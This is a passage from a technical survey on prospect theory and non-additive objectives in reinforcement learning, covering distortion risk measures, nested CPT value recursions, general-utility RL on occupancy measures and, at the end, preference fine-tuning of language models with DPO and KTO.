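The last equation ties the treatment of losses to the treatment of gains. If $h$ is the 1992 function for gains, it gives 0.712 for a 90% chance, so a 10% chance of a loss must get a weight of 0.288. The 1992 function for losses gives it 0.170. CPT lets the designer choose the weighting functions for gains and losses separately. But the restriction has the advantage that adding a constant to every outcome raises a distortion risk measure by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not depend on where zero is set.

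Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes, belongs to this family. For the worst 10%, $w_-(p)$ is $10p$ up to a probability of 0.1 and 1 after that. The marginal valuation rises by 10 for each unit of return below the 10th percentile of the policy's returns and is flat above it, so the gradient does not distinguish a fair result from an excellent one. Because $w_-$ has a kink at 0.1, the smoothness assumptions fail here as well.

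Nithia Vijayan and L.A. Prashanth derived a policy gradient for distortion risk measures in 2021, and Lepel and Barakat's theorem includes theirs as a special case. The two algorithms still differ on finite samples. The earlier one estimates how the whole distribution of returns changes with the parameters, while the newer one attaches a multiplier to each episode.

### Using curvature to leave saddle points

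*Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) addresses the saddle points where a gradient method may stop. At a saddle the gradient is zero, but the second derivatives can be used to find a direction that still leads upward. The method estimates both from sampled episodes, builds a local quadratic model of the score, and moves to the point that maximizes the model minus a cubic penalty on step length. It reaches a point where the gradient is small and no direction curves upward by much. The number of episodes it needs grows as $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, a rate that Pachal and colleagues confirm in the version they published in 2026. Lepel and Barakat incorrectly give the rate as $\epsilon^{-3}$.

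This guarantee is stronger than Lepel and Barakat's but covers a narrower class of objectives. The weighting function must have three bounded derivatives, and the objective cannot include a reference point or a curved utility. Lepel and Barakat list a similar method for the full CPT value as future work.

The class is wider in one respect, because Pachal and colleagues also allow functions $h$ that rise and then fall. One example is $h(p) = p - p^2$, which gives the Gini deviation, a measure of how spread out the returns are. A program that maximizes the Gini deviation can choose a dominated option, since an even chance of losing 10 or nothing scores 2.5, while a sure 0 scores 0. CPT and the ordinary distortion risk measures rule this out because their weighting functions never decrease.

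Pachal and colleagues nevertheless got good results with the Gini deviation. The results below are averages over ten training runs in a grid where the shortest path runs beside a cliff.

| Trained on | Mean return | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −16.0 | −24 | −16 |
| Gini deviation | −13.6 | −123 | −12 |

The program trained on spread took the short path and occasionally fell. It still had the better average return, so the other program had not found the best policy for its own objective. In a simulated walking task, the mean return was 103.0 with unweighted probabilities, 114.4 with a function that gives more weight to good outcomes, and 124.8 with the Gini deviation. Pachal and colleagues suggest that emphasizing the best episodes speeds up learning, but in Markowitz and colleagues' obstacle courses, emphasizing bad episodes worked better. The weights that make a program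 learn faster seem to depend on the task, and they need not be the ones that match people's preferences.

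## Prospect theory applied at each step

Methods that evaluate the complete return need the whole distribution of returns, as Prashanth and colleagues point out, and they lose the Bellman equation. Applying prospect theory at each step, to the immediate reward and the value of the next state, restores the equation. Planning then works backward one step at a time, as it does with an additive objective. But this stepwise objective expresses a different preference from one applied to the complete return, and the two can lead to different choices even with a pair of bets.

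### Nesting one valuation inside another

Lin (2013), in *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, replaces the average in the Bellman equation with the CPT value:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{C}\bigl(R_{t+1} + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\bigr).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the actions in state $s$, and $\mathbb{C}$ is taken over the randomness in both the action and the next state. Written out, the value at the start is $\mathbb{C}(R_1 + \mathbb{C}(R_2 + \mathbb{C}(R_3 + \cdots)))$. Nesting ordinary averages this way gives the average of the total reward, but nesting CPT values can give a different result from the CPT value of the total reward.

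Lin takes the nested value as the objective and proves that working backward maximizes it. The proof relies on monotonicity, meaning that a better continuation in every next state never lowers the value of the current state. Andrzej Ruszczyński's earlier work on nested risk measures also required convexity and required that adding a sure amount to every outcome add the same amount to the value. CPT generally violates both conditions, but Lin's proof works without them.

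The nested objective is time-consistent by construction, because the later part of a plan affects today's value only through the value that part will have when it begins.

### Two bets with three values

Suppose a bet wins 200 or loses 100 with equal chances. Losses are multiplied by 2.25, utility is otherwise linear, and probabilities are not reweighted. One bet is then worth $\tfrac12 \times 200 - \tfrac12 \times 2.25 \times 100 = -12.5$. Two independent bets have a total of 400 with probability ¼, 100 with probability ½ and −200 with probability ¼. Judged by that total, they are worth $100 + 50 - 112.5 = 37.5$.

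| How the two bets are judged | Value |
|---|---|
| Separately, adding the two values | −25 |
| Nested, with the second bet's value inside the first | −32.8 |
| Together, by their total | +37.5 |

Nesting gives the lowest value because it applies loss aversion twice. The second bet lowers both outcomes of the first by 12.5, to 187.5 and −112.5, and the loss factor then multiplies the reduction in the losing outcome again.

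In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down one bet of this size but would have accepted a hundred of them. Someone who judges the bets by their total outcome can hold both preferences, but an agent with a nested objective refuses the hundred bets as well.

Judging each reward separately suits outcomes that people experience one at a time, such as daily pain that a patient compares with a usual level. If the probabilities are not reweighted, this requires no new algorithm, because the objective $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t u(R_t)]$ is additive, with $u(R_t)$ as the reward.

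### The length of a step

With probability weighting, a nested value also depends on how finely the designer divides time. Suppose a program runs a 0.1% risk of an accident in each of 100 short steps, and an accident gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. The overall risk is 9.5%. The table applies the 1992 weighting function for losses to the same overall risk, divided in three ways.

| Number of steps judged | Risk in each step | Effective weight of an accident |
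|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.57 |

Nested probability weighting overweights the small risk at each step, and the excess accumulates. A traffic program that decides every second would therefore be much more cautious than one that decides every ten seconds, even with the same road and travelers. A designer who uses nested weighting has to justify the step length as part of the preference.

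Two of Lin's examples show how strongly nested weights can affect the choice of policy. Both use linear utility without a loss factor. In the first, a person chooses each period between a job that moves them up one income level and a business that makes them super-rich with probability 0.001 and poor otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.5, the policy that maximizes expected reward never starts a business. The nested policy starts one 86% to 88% of the time, unless the person is already super-rich. Lin's weighting function gives the 0.1% chance a weight of 5.8%, about four times the weight under the 1992 function for gains.

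In the second example, a patient chooses each month between waiting, with a 0.118% risk of death, and having an organ transplant, with a 9.2% risk. Lin chose the figures for illustration. Waiting every month maximizes expected life, at about 847 months. Under the nested CPT policy, the patient waits with probability 0.868 each month and otherwise has the transplant, which therefore comes within eight months on average. On Lin's figures, expected life under this policy is about 556 months, hardly more than the 554 months from an immediate transplant. A patient might reasonably give up some expected life for less risk, but it is hard to see why they would want to decide by monthly lottery.

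### When the recursion has more than one solution

In a discounted problem with no fixed end, the value must satisfy an equation in which it appears on both sides. The ordinary Bellman equation has exactly one solution because each update is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $d$, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after the update, so repeated updates converge to the same values from any starting guess. Lin proves the same for nested CPT values when utility is linear and rewards are bounded and all have the same sign.

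Loss aversion can destroy this property. For example, if a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step, with no randomness, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a loss factor of 2.25, the recursion is $V = u(1 + 0.9V)$. One solution is $V = 10$, the ordinary value. Another is $V \approx -2.2$, because $1 - 0.9 \times 2.2$ is about −0.98, and multiplying by 2.25 gives −2.2 again. An initial estimate above −2.2 climbs to 10, while a lower one falls without limit, even though every reward is positive. A contraction requires the slope of the utility function times $\gamma$ to be below 1. With a loss factor of 2.25, $\gamma$ must be below 0.44.

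Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, define a CPT value for each action and learn it from experience, without a model of the environment. Their learner minimizes costs $c$, and its recursion is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{C}\Bigl(c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

They state that this is a contraction if the utility functions are invertible and differentiable and their slopes never increase. A contraction would make the learned values converge to a unique solution, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state. But the conditions on the utility functions don't limit the size of the slope. For example, the utility function $10x$ for gains satisfies them but multiplies differences by ten. The paper's experiments avoid the problem because every cost is at least 1, and the exponent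 of 0.88 keeps the slope below 1 at those costs.

The theorem also covers a different calculation from the one the algorithm performs. The recursion averages over next states before it applies $\mathbb{C}$, so if an action's cost is known, nothing random is left and the probability weights have no effect. The algorithm instead samples next states and weights them by rank, which is close to Lin's nesting. Suppose an action costs 1 and leads to a state with future costs of 10 with probability 0.9, or to one with future costs of 50 with probability 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and linear utility, the recursion gives $1 + 0.9 \times 14 = 13.6$. The algorithm gives about 16.7, because it weights the higher-cost state by 0.186 instead of 0.1.

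### Obstacles in a grid

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested two versions of their method in small grids where the learner had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. CPT-SARSA updates its action values after each step, and CPT-Actor-Critic also adjusts a separate policy. A move went in the intended direction 90% of the time. The penalty was 1 for an ordinary cell and 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the four obstacles in the larger grid. In 100 test runs of each method, no learner hit the obstacle with the penalty of 40. The table gives the average number of visits per run to the other three.

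| Cost of the obstacle | Ordinary Q-learning | CPT-SARSA | CPT-Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 0.01 | 1.87 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 0.03 | 1.42 |

The ordinary learner visited the lowest-cost obstacle 30 times, too often for its objective to explain. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering among free cells forever has a total cost of 10, the same as a single visit to that obstacle. A learner that had minimized its expected cost would have stayed away, so the baseline had probably not finished learning.

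The paper concludes that the CPT learners behave more like a human user, but its experiments included no people. Loss aversion did not affect the results, because every outcome was a positive cost and the utility functions had no loss factor. To estimate the weights, the learner has to repeat the same action from the same state many times, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a car on a road.

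### Learning that depends on where it starts

The slope condition is the starting point for Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Their version leaves the probabilities alone and passes the next state's value through a smooth S-shaped curve $u$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; u\Bigl(\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

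If the slope of $u$ stays below $1/\gamma$, the equation has one solution, and the learner converges to it. If $u$ is steeper, there can be several solutions. For example, suppose a single state gives a reward of 2 at every step, $\gamma = 0.8$, and $u(x) = 10/(1 + e^{-2(x-5)})$, which rises from 0 to 10 around a reference point of 5. Values of about 2.02, 4.65 and 10 all solve the equation. A learner that starts above 4.65 converges to 10, and one that starts below it converges to 2.02.

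Borkar and Chandak prove that learning of this kind still converges from typical starting points. Raising one estimate never lowers the target for another, so the estimates can't cycle forever from those points. One solution has the highest values for every state and action, and one has the lowest, though they may be the same solution. At most one solution has all its values above the steep part of the curve, and at most one has them all below. Any such solution is stable, but a solution with all its values within the steep part is unstable. For the proof, they add a little noise to the estimates and have the learner occasionally act at random.

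Their simulations used randomly generated problems with up to 100 states and 100 actions. When the curve was gradual, the researchers found one solution. When it was very steep, the learner usually ended at the highest or lowest solution, depending on where it started. The researchers found four stable solutions only in a special case they built, with four states and two actions. Applying the curve to the reward as well as the future value pushed high solutions higher and low ones lower.

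Programmers often start a learner with high estimates so that it will explore. Here, the same choice can also determine how much value the learner assigns to the future, so the designer is setting a preference as well as a technical parameter.

Q-learning can also produce S-shaped values without such a curve. Chen tested an ordinary Q-learner that didn't know the transition probabilities in environments with a catastrophic state. Its learned values correlated with the exact solution at 0.98 in the growing environment and 1.00 in the shrinking one.

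### Several learners and simulated people

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Prospect Theory* (Danis, Parmacek, Dunajsky and Ramasubramanian, 2023) extends the CPT value of an action to several programs that share an environment. In a second version, a program can draw on what more experienced ones have learned. The paper proves convergence and tests the programs on reaching a target without hitting obstacles or one another. As in the single-learner study, it compares their behavior with what a person might do rather than with observed human behavior.

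*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) matches simulated people with prospect-theory preferences against reward-maximizing programs in seven two-player games with two actions per player. The learning "human" learns ordinary action values and applies the CPT formula only when it chooses an action, so the formula isn't nested and the estimates of the future contain no distortion. An "aware human" knows the payoffs and expects the opponent to make its best reply.

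The effect of the distortion depended on the game. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, it hardly changed behavior, and both sides defected. In a one-shot game designed to have no ordinary equilibrium under prospect theory, it changed nearly half of the learning human's choices under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. In Chicken, where each player tries to make the other give way, two aware humans always ended up with the worst joint outcome.

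Neither the simulated people nor the programs earned clearly more reward overall. Some of the unusual behavior may not come from prospect theory. In a game built to show that prospect-theory players cannot settle into a mixture of actions, two ordinary reward-maximizers also failed to settle into one. Waldner and colleagues present the model as an early framework, not a prediction of how people will behave.

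### A plan that looks worse halfway through

Judging the whole return avoids the dependence on step length, but it can make choices inconsistent over time. Loss aversion alone does not cause this inconsistency if the reference point stays fixed. In the two-bet example, taking the second bet raises a person's expected utility from −225 to −175 if they lost the first, and from 200 to 250 if they won it, so they take it as planned in either case. If the reference point moves to their current position after the first bet, the second is worth −12.5 and they refuse it.

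Probability weighting causes the conflict even with a fixed reference point. In *Discrete-time behavioral portfolio selection under cumulative prospect theory*, Shi, Cui and Li study three models of multi-period investment and describe only the two without probability weighting as time-consistent.

The economist Nicholas Barberis explored the consequences in *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012). In a simplified version of his model, a casino offers up to five fair bets of 1, and the gambler has linear utility, a loss factor of 1.5, a reference point of 0 and the 1992 probability weights. A single bet is worth −0.26, so the gambler would refuse it. But suppose they plan to leave after the first loss and otherwise play all five rounds. They can then lose at most 1, and they have a 1-in-32 chance of winning 5. Overweighting that small chance helps give the plan a value of +0.17, so the gambler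 enters the casino.

Inside the casino, the same preferences recommend breaking the plan.

| Situation | Plan | Value of leaving | Value of one more bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the first bet | Leave | −1.50 | −1.36 |
| Won the first four bets | Bet again | 4.00 | 3.84 |

After a loss, one more bet offers an even chance of getting back to zero or losing 2, and the loss of 2 has a weight of only 0.454. After four wins, the once-rare jackpot has a probability of one half, and its weight is now less than its probability.

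The gambler's behavior depends on whether they foresee the change of mind and whether they can commit to the plan. A gambler who can commit enters and follows the plan. A naive gambler enters with the same plan, not foreseeing the change of mind, and keeps playing after a loss. A gambler who foresees the change but cannot commit works backward from the last round. They see that they would leave as soon as they were ahead and so could never win the jackpot, so they don't enter.

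Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack proved in *Until the Bitter End* (2015) that a naive agent with prospect-theory preferences may never stop gambling, even at unfavorable odds. This happens because probability weighting makes some long shots attractive from any position. With the full 1992 parameters, for example, a 1% chance of winning 70 and a 99% chance of losing 1 has a CPT value of +0.20, although it loses 0.29 on average. If the agent can bet in small enough amounts, it can construct such a long shot by planning to stop after a small loss or a much larger gain. When the small loss comes, a new plan of the same kind looks attractive, and the agent continues until its money runs out. The result holds only if the agent overweights small probabilities enough to outweigh loss aversion, as it does with the 1992 parameters.

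### Who keeps to the plan

The whole-return methods of Prashanth and colleagues and of Lepel and Barakat assume commitment. They score a complete policy from the start of the episode, and the trained program then follows that policy without re-evaluating it. If an engineer retrains the program partway through an episode, applying the same objective only to the remaining outcomes, the program behaves like the naive gambler. Neither method looks for the best plan that later versions of the program would still follow.

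A program can stick to a plan more easily than the person it serves. A patient may agree to a course of treatment at the start and want to abandon it in the third week, without having learned anything unexpected, because probabilities that were once small have become large. The designer then has to decide whether the program should serve the patient's original preference or their current one. If the patient can override the program, the designer should also account for likely overrides in the original plan, since a treatment that is best when completed may be a poor choice for someone who will stop halfway.

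## Objectives defined on how often states are visited

Another way to relax the additive objective is to score how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, averaged over all its episodes. Such an objective can reward a robot for exploring a building evenly or for copying a demonstrator. It cannot express prospect theory, though, because prospect theory's weighting function transforms the probabilities of returns, and two policies with the same average frequencies can have very different distributions of returns.

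### The expected return as a weighted sum of visits

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$\lambda_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, P_\pi(S_t = s, A_t = a).$$

The expected return is a weighted sum of these numbers,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \lambda_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for the action. If a policy averages three visits to a state worth 2 and one visit to a state worth −1, its undiscounted return averages 5, whichever episodes the visits fall in.

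Reinforcement learning with general utilities replaces this linear function with a nonlinear one, $F(\lambda_\pi)$. When $F$ is concave, researchers also call the problem convex reinforcement learning, because maximizing $F$ is the same as minimizing the convex function $-F$.

*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) describes which occupancy measures are possible. The expected visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the expected visits that lead into it. Any nonnegative numbers $\lambda(s,a)$ that satisfy these linear equations are the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\lambda(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \lambda(s,a')$. A weighted average of two possible occupancy measures is therefore also possible. Policies with memory add no further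 occupancy measures, because each has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy.

### Exploration, imitation and fairness

Let $d(s)$ be the share of a policy's discounted visits that go to state $s$. To make a program explore, a designer can maximize the entropy

$$F = -\sum_s d(s) \log d(s),$$

which is highest when the program spends equal time in every state. For three rooms with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.90, and for equal shares it is 1.10.

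To make the program imitate a demonstrator whose shares are $d_E(s)$, the designer can maximize

$$F = -\sum_s d(s) \log \frac{d(s)}{d_E(s)}.$$

This is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It reaches its maximum of zero only when the two sets of shares match.

Suppose there are several reward functions, and let $J_k$ be the expected return under the $k$-th. Maximizing $\sum_k \log J_k$ or $\min_k J_k$ favors policies that serve every objective. The minimum can also represent the preference of a parent who has one cinema ticket for two children and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. If $J_k$ is child $k$'s chance of getting the ticket, the minimum is 0 when the parent gives it to one child and 0.5 when a fair coin decides.

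### A temporary reward

When $F$ is nonlinear, a state's value can't be defined separately from how often the policy visits states. In the exploration problem, the benefit of entering the third room depends on how often the policy goes there in all its other episodes. Even a complete record of the current episode doesn't contain that information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Bellman equation fails and that methods based on it, such as Q-learning, no longer apply.

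A policy gradient still works. By the chain rule, a change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ changes the utility by

$$\nabla_\theta F(\lambda_\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda(s,a)}\, \nabla_\theta \lambda_\pi(s,a).$$

For an additive objective, the gradient is the same sum with $r(s,a)$ in place of the derivative. The program can therefore use the derivative at its current frequencies as a temporary reward, take one ordinary policy-gradient step, and then compute a new reward.

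For entropy, the temporary reward of a state is $-\log d(s) - 1$, apart from a constant factor. The three rooms have rewards of −0.49, 0.20 and 1.30, so the program moves toward the room it has visited least. A program that fully maximized these rewards would stay in the third room forever, so each reward should guide only a small step. Once the shares are equal, every room has a reward of 0.10 and all policies are equally good under that reward. Therefore, no fixed reward can make visiting the rooms equally often the only optimal behavior.

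In 2020, Zhang and colleagues avoided computing the derivative because estimates of visit frequencies converge slowly when there are many states. They instead obtained the gradient by solving a separate max-min problem over possible rewards. In *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023), Kumar and colleagues derived the simpler formula with the temporary reward and argued that it is as easy to use as the ordinary policy gradient.

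However, their rule for learning the frequencies step by step has an error: it calculates the expected visits to a state from the state after it instead of the states before it. Suppose a policy moves from its starting state to a second state and stays there, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The correct discounted visits are 1 and 9, but the rule converges to 1 and 0. Counting visits in sampled episodes avoids this error.

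Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for concave utilities, gradient steps reach the best policy, not just a local optimum. The proof covers policies with a separate set of action probabilities for each state. The utility is generally not concave in those probabilities, but it is concave in the occupancy measure. Moving a tenth of the way from the current occupancy measure to the best one gives another possible occupancy measure, and by concavity this closes at least a tenth of the gap in utility. A small change can therefore always improve a policy that is not optimal. After $t$ updates with exact gradients, the remaining gap is of order $1/t$.

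### Larger problems

A table of visit counts becomes useless when a program rarely visits the same state twice. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a probability distribution with $m$ parameters to the visited states, choosing the parameters that make those states most likely. With $n$ samples, the error in the estimated frequencies shrinks as $\sqrt{m/n}$, regardless of the number of states. The method needs a number of samples proportional to $m/\epsilon^2$ to bring the average squared length of the gradient below $\epsilon$. If the utility is concave, it needs a number proportional to $m/\epsilon^4$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible score. This second guarantee requires a strong assumption about the policy, which holds for tables of action probabilities but is hard to relax for other policies. Their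 later version, *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2025), concentrates on when the method finds the global optimum.

They tested the method on groups of programs that had to reach separate goals in a grid and could learn from demonstrations. Counting visits worked fairly well with 100 joint states, but the fitted distribution did much better with 1,000 and 10,000. Counting was not feasible in a battle from the video game StarCraft II.

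These guarantees assume that the program's episodes already cover the states that matter. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) removes that assumption for environments whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. Its program adds a bonus to actions whose consequences are uncertain, which leads it to collect the missing data. It needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$ if it collects new ones for every update. Reusing old episodes reduces this to $1/\epsilon^2$, up to an error that depends on the class of policies. Both rates match those for additive objectives in similar settings.

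The results of Lin and colleagues suit exploration and imitation better than fairness, because they require the temporary reward of each state-action pair to depend on the frequency of only that pair or a limited number of pairs. With the fairness objective $\sum_k \log J_k$, the temporary reward depends on every pair that contributes to $J_k$, and the bound gets worse as the number of these pairs grows.

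Another approach does nearly all the training before the objective is chosen. Forward-backward methods learn a family of policies from recorded data without rewards, and label each policy with a short vector. Given an additive reward, they compute the label of a suitable policy directly, which researchers call zero-shot learning. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out that such a family may contain only deterministic policies. In a problem with one state and two actions, the policy with the highest entropy takes each action half the time, so a family of deterministic policies does not include it.

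Their method, Soft FB, gives the policies a bonus for randomizing during training. With unlimited capacity and exact training, the family then contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any differentiable utility. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that policy. In a simple test environment, Bagatella and colleagues drew 1,024 labels at random, predicted each policy's visit frequencies and kept the policy with the highest predicted score. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the same kind of prediction model for both methods.

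| Objective | Forward-backward | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Additive reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a demonstrator who randomizes | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Exploration | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robustness | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The constrained result is very uncertain (±0.52). On a simulated walking robot, Soft FB raised the entropy over states and actions from 9.86 to 18.01, but raised the entropy over states alone only from 12.56 to 13.97. Most of the gain therefore came from more random actions rather than reaching new states.

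### Same visits, different returns

Lin and colleagues' guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the learned policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. This is as good as randomizing at every step if the objective depends only on how often states are visited on average, but it may not be as good for a person who lives through just one episode.

Suppose an episode has two steps, and each step offers an action worth +1 and an action worth −1. One policy tosses a coin to choose the first action and repeats it at the second step. Another tosses a new coin at each step. A third tosses a coin to choose the first action and takes the other action at the second step. All three take each action half the time at each step, so their occupancy measures are identical. The last column uses the 1992 parameters and a reference point of 0.

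| Policy | Returns | Average of the worst half | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action twice | 2 or −2, equally likely | −2 | −1.11 |
| New toss each step | 2 (25%), 0 (50%), −2 (25%) | −1 | −0.68 |
| Opposite actions | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

No function of the occupancy measure can give these policies different scores, so none can reproduce the CPT value of the return. This is true even without probability weighting, because the S-shaped utility function still gives the policies different values (−1.15, −0.58 and 0) under the true probabilities.

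The third column is the conditional value-at-risk for the worst 50% of outcomes. Several papers on general utilities list risk aversion as an application, and *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) expresses conditional value-at-risk as a function of the state frequencies. The example shows that average frequencies do not determine it.

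The example requires memory, because the first and third policies must remember their first action. For a memoryless policy, the frequencies determine the action probabilities in every state the policy visits, so in a known environment they also determine the distribution of returns. Subramani and colleagues compare objectives only on memoryless policies, so this limitation cannot appear in their comparison. But memory is often worthwhile under prospect theory, so a designer can't avoid the problem by considering only memoryless policies.

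Adding the running total of rewards to the state removes the limitation. The frequencies of the final totals are then the distribution of returns, and the CPT value becomes a function of the occupancy measure. The derivative of the CPT value with respect to the frequency of a final total is the multiplier $\varphi$ in Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient, so their method also uses a temporary reward, given at the end of the episode. The guarantee of a global optimum no longer holds, because with the 1992 weighting function the objective is neither concave nor convex.

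### Scoring each episode's own visits

Mutti and colleagues criticize the standard objective for a related reason. A trading strategy or a course of medical treatment may run only once, so its average frequencies over infinitely many episodes may matter to nobody. They propose to score the frequencies $d_n$ that actually occur in $n$ episodes and then average the scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(d_n)\bigr] \quad \text{instead of} \quad F\bigl(\mathbb{E}[d_n]\bigr).$$

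If $F$ is linear, applying it to the average frequencies gives the same result as averaging its value over episodes, so the distinction never arises for additive objectives. In the two-step example, let $F$ be the entropy of the action frequencies. All three policies score 0.69 on their average frequencies. When each episode is scored separately, taking the same action twice always scores 0, tossing a new coin each step averages 0.35, and taking opposite actions always scores 0.69.

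For $n = 1$, the finite-trial objective is the expected value of a trajectory utility $F(d_\tau)$, where $d_\tau$ contains the frequencies within trajectory $\tau$, so a deterministic policy with memory can be optimal. If each action in each state has a fixed reward, the frequencies in an undiscounted episode of known length determine its return. The objective can then express loss aversion and a reference point for the total. Like any expected trajectory utility, it can't express probability weighting. It also can't express the peak-end rule in general, because undiscounted frequencies don't show which moment came last.

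A drawback of the change is that the objective no longer favors the parent's coin toss for the cinema ticket, which scores 0 in every episode because one child always misses out. A city that wants two roads to get equal green time over a year could use average frequencies. If it wants them to get equal time every day, it should score each day separately, because otherwise the program could toss a coin each morning and favor one road until night.

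Mutti and colleagues show that the loss from optimizing average frequencies when only $n$ episodes count shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also suggest that the difference fades in infinitely long episodes. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that it can persist. In its counterexample, a program chooses once between two states, stays in the chosen state forever, and tries to minimize the sum of the squared frequencies. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the program chooses by flipping a fair coin, the average frequencies are 0.1 for the starting state and 0.45 for each of the others, so the sum of their squares is 0.415. Any single episode has frequencies of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, for a sum of 0.82. Longer episodes don't close this gap, because the program never chooses again.

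*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) optimizes the single-episode version by adding the discounted visits so far to the state and scoring them at the end. The Bellman equation then holds again, but the number of augmented states grows very quickly as episodes get longer. The paper proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof turns a classic puzzle into a decision process. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, the program decides one by one which numbers to include, and its score is the squared distance between their sum and the target. A perfect score is possible only if some of the numbers add up to the target exactly. Because that score depends on a single running total, rounding the total, as Peng and colleagues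 do, would make the search manageable but the answer approximate.

Santos and colleagues search ahead only from the program's current situation, which avoids solving the whole problem. At each step, their planner simulates 4,000 possible continuations and picks the most promising action. It beat the policy with the best average frequencies in eight of nine tests and tied with it in the ninth. In one test, which had three kinds of penalty and scored each episode by the largest, the planner averaged 1.07, compared with 1.17 for that policy and 1.23 for random actions. The method requires a simulator of the environment and a record of visits to every state and action, which may be impractical when there are many states and actions.

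## Prospect theory in language model training

Language model training routinely scores whole trajectories. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the trajectory is the finished response. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges the whole response, so the designer doesn't need to assign a reward to each token and add them up. The response can be treated as a single choice, as in a bandit problem.

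Developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses first and keep a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then fit a reward function $r$ to people's comparisons of responses and train the model $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

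where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model. The best policy $\pi^*$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the reward equals $\beta \log \bigl(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$ plus a constant for the prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses this relation to skip the reward model. It defines each response's reward as $\beta$ times the response's log ratio. If $a$ is the reward of the preferred response and $b$ that of the rejected one, DPO minimizes $-\log \sigma(a - b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function.

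### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a label, desirable or undesirable, for each response. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) starts from an implied reward, which is the log ratio without the factor $\beta$:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

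The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implied reward is a sum over tokens. KTO applies its value curve to this sum, just as a designer can apply a utility function to a return.

The reference point $z_0$ is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which equals the average implied reward of the responses that the current model would write. The value of a response is

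$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\bigl(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

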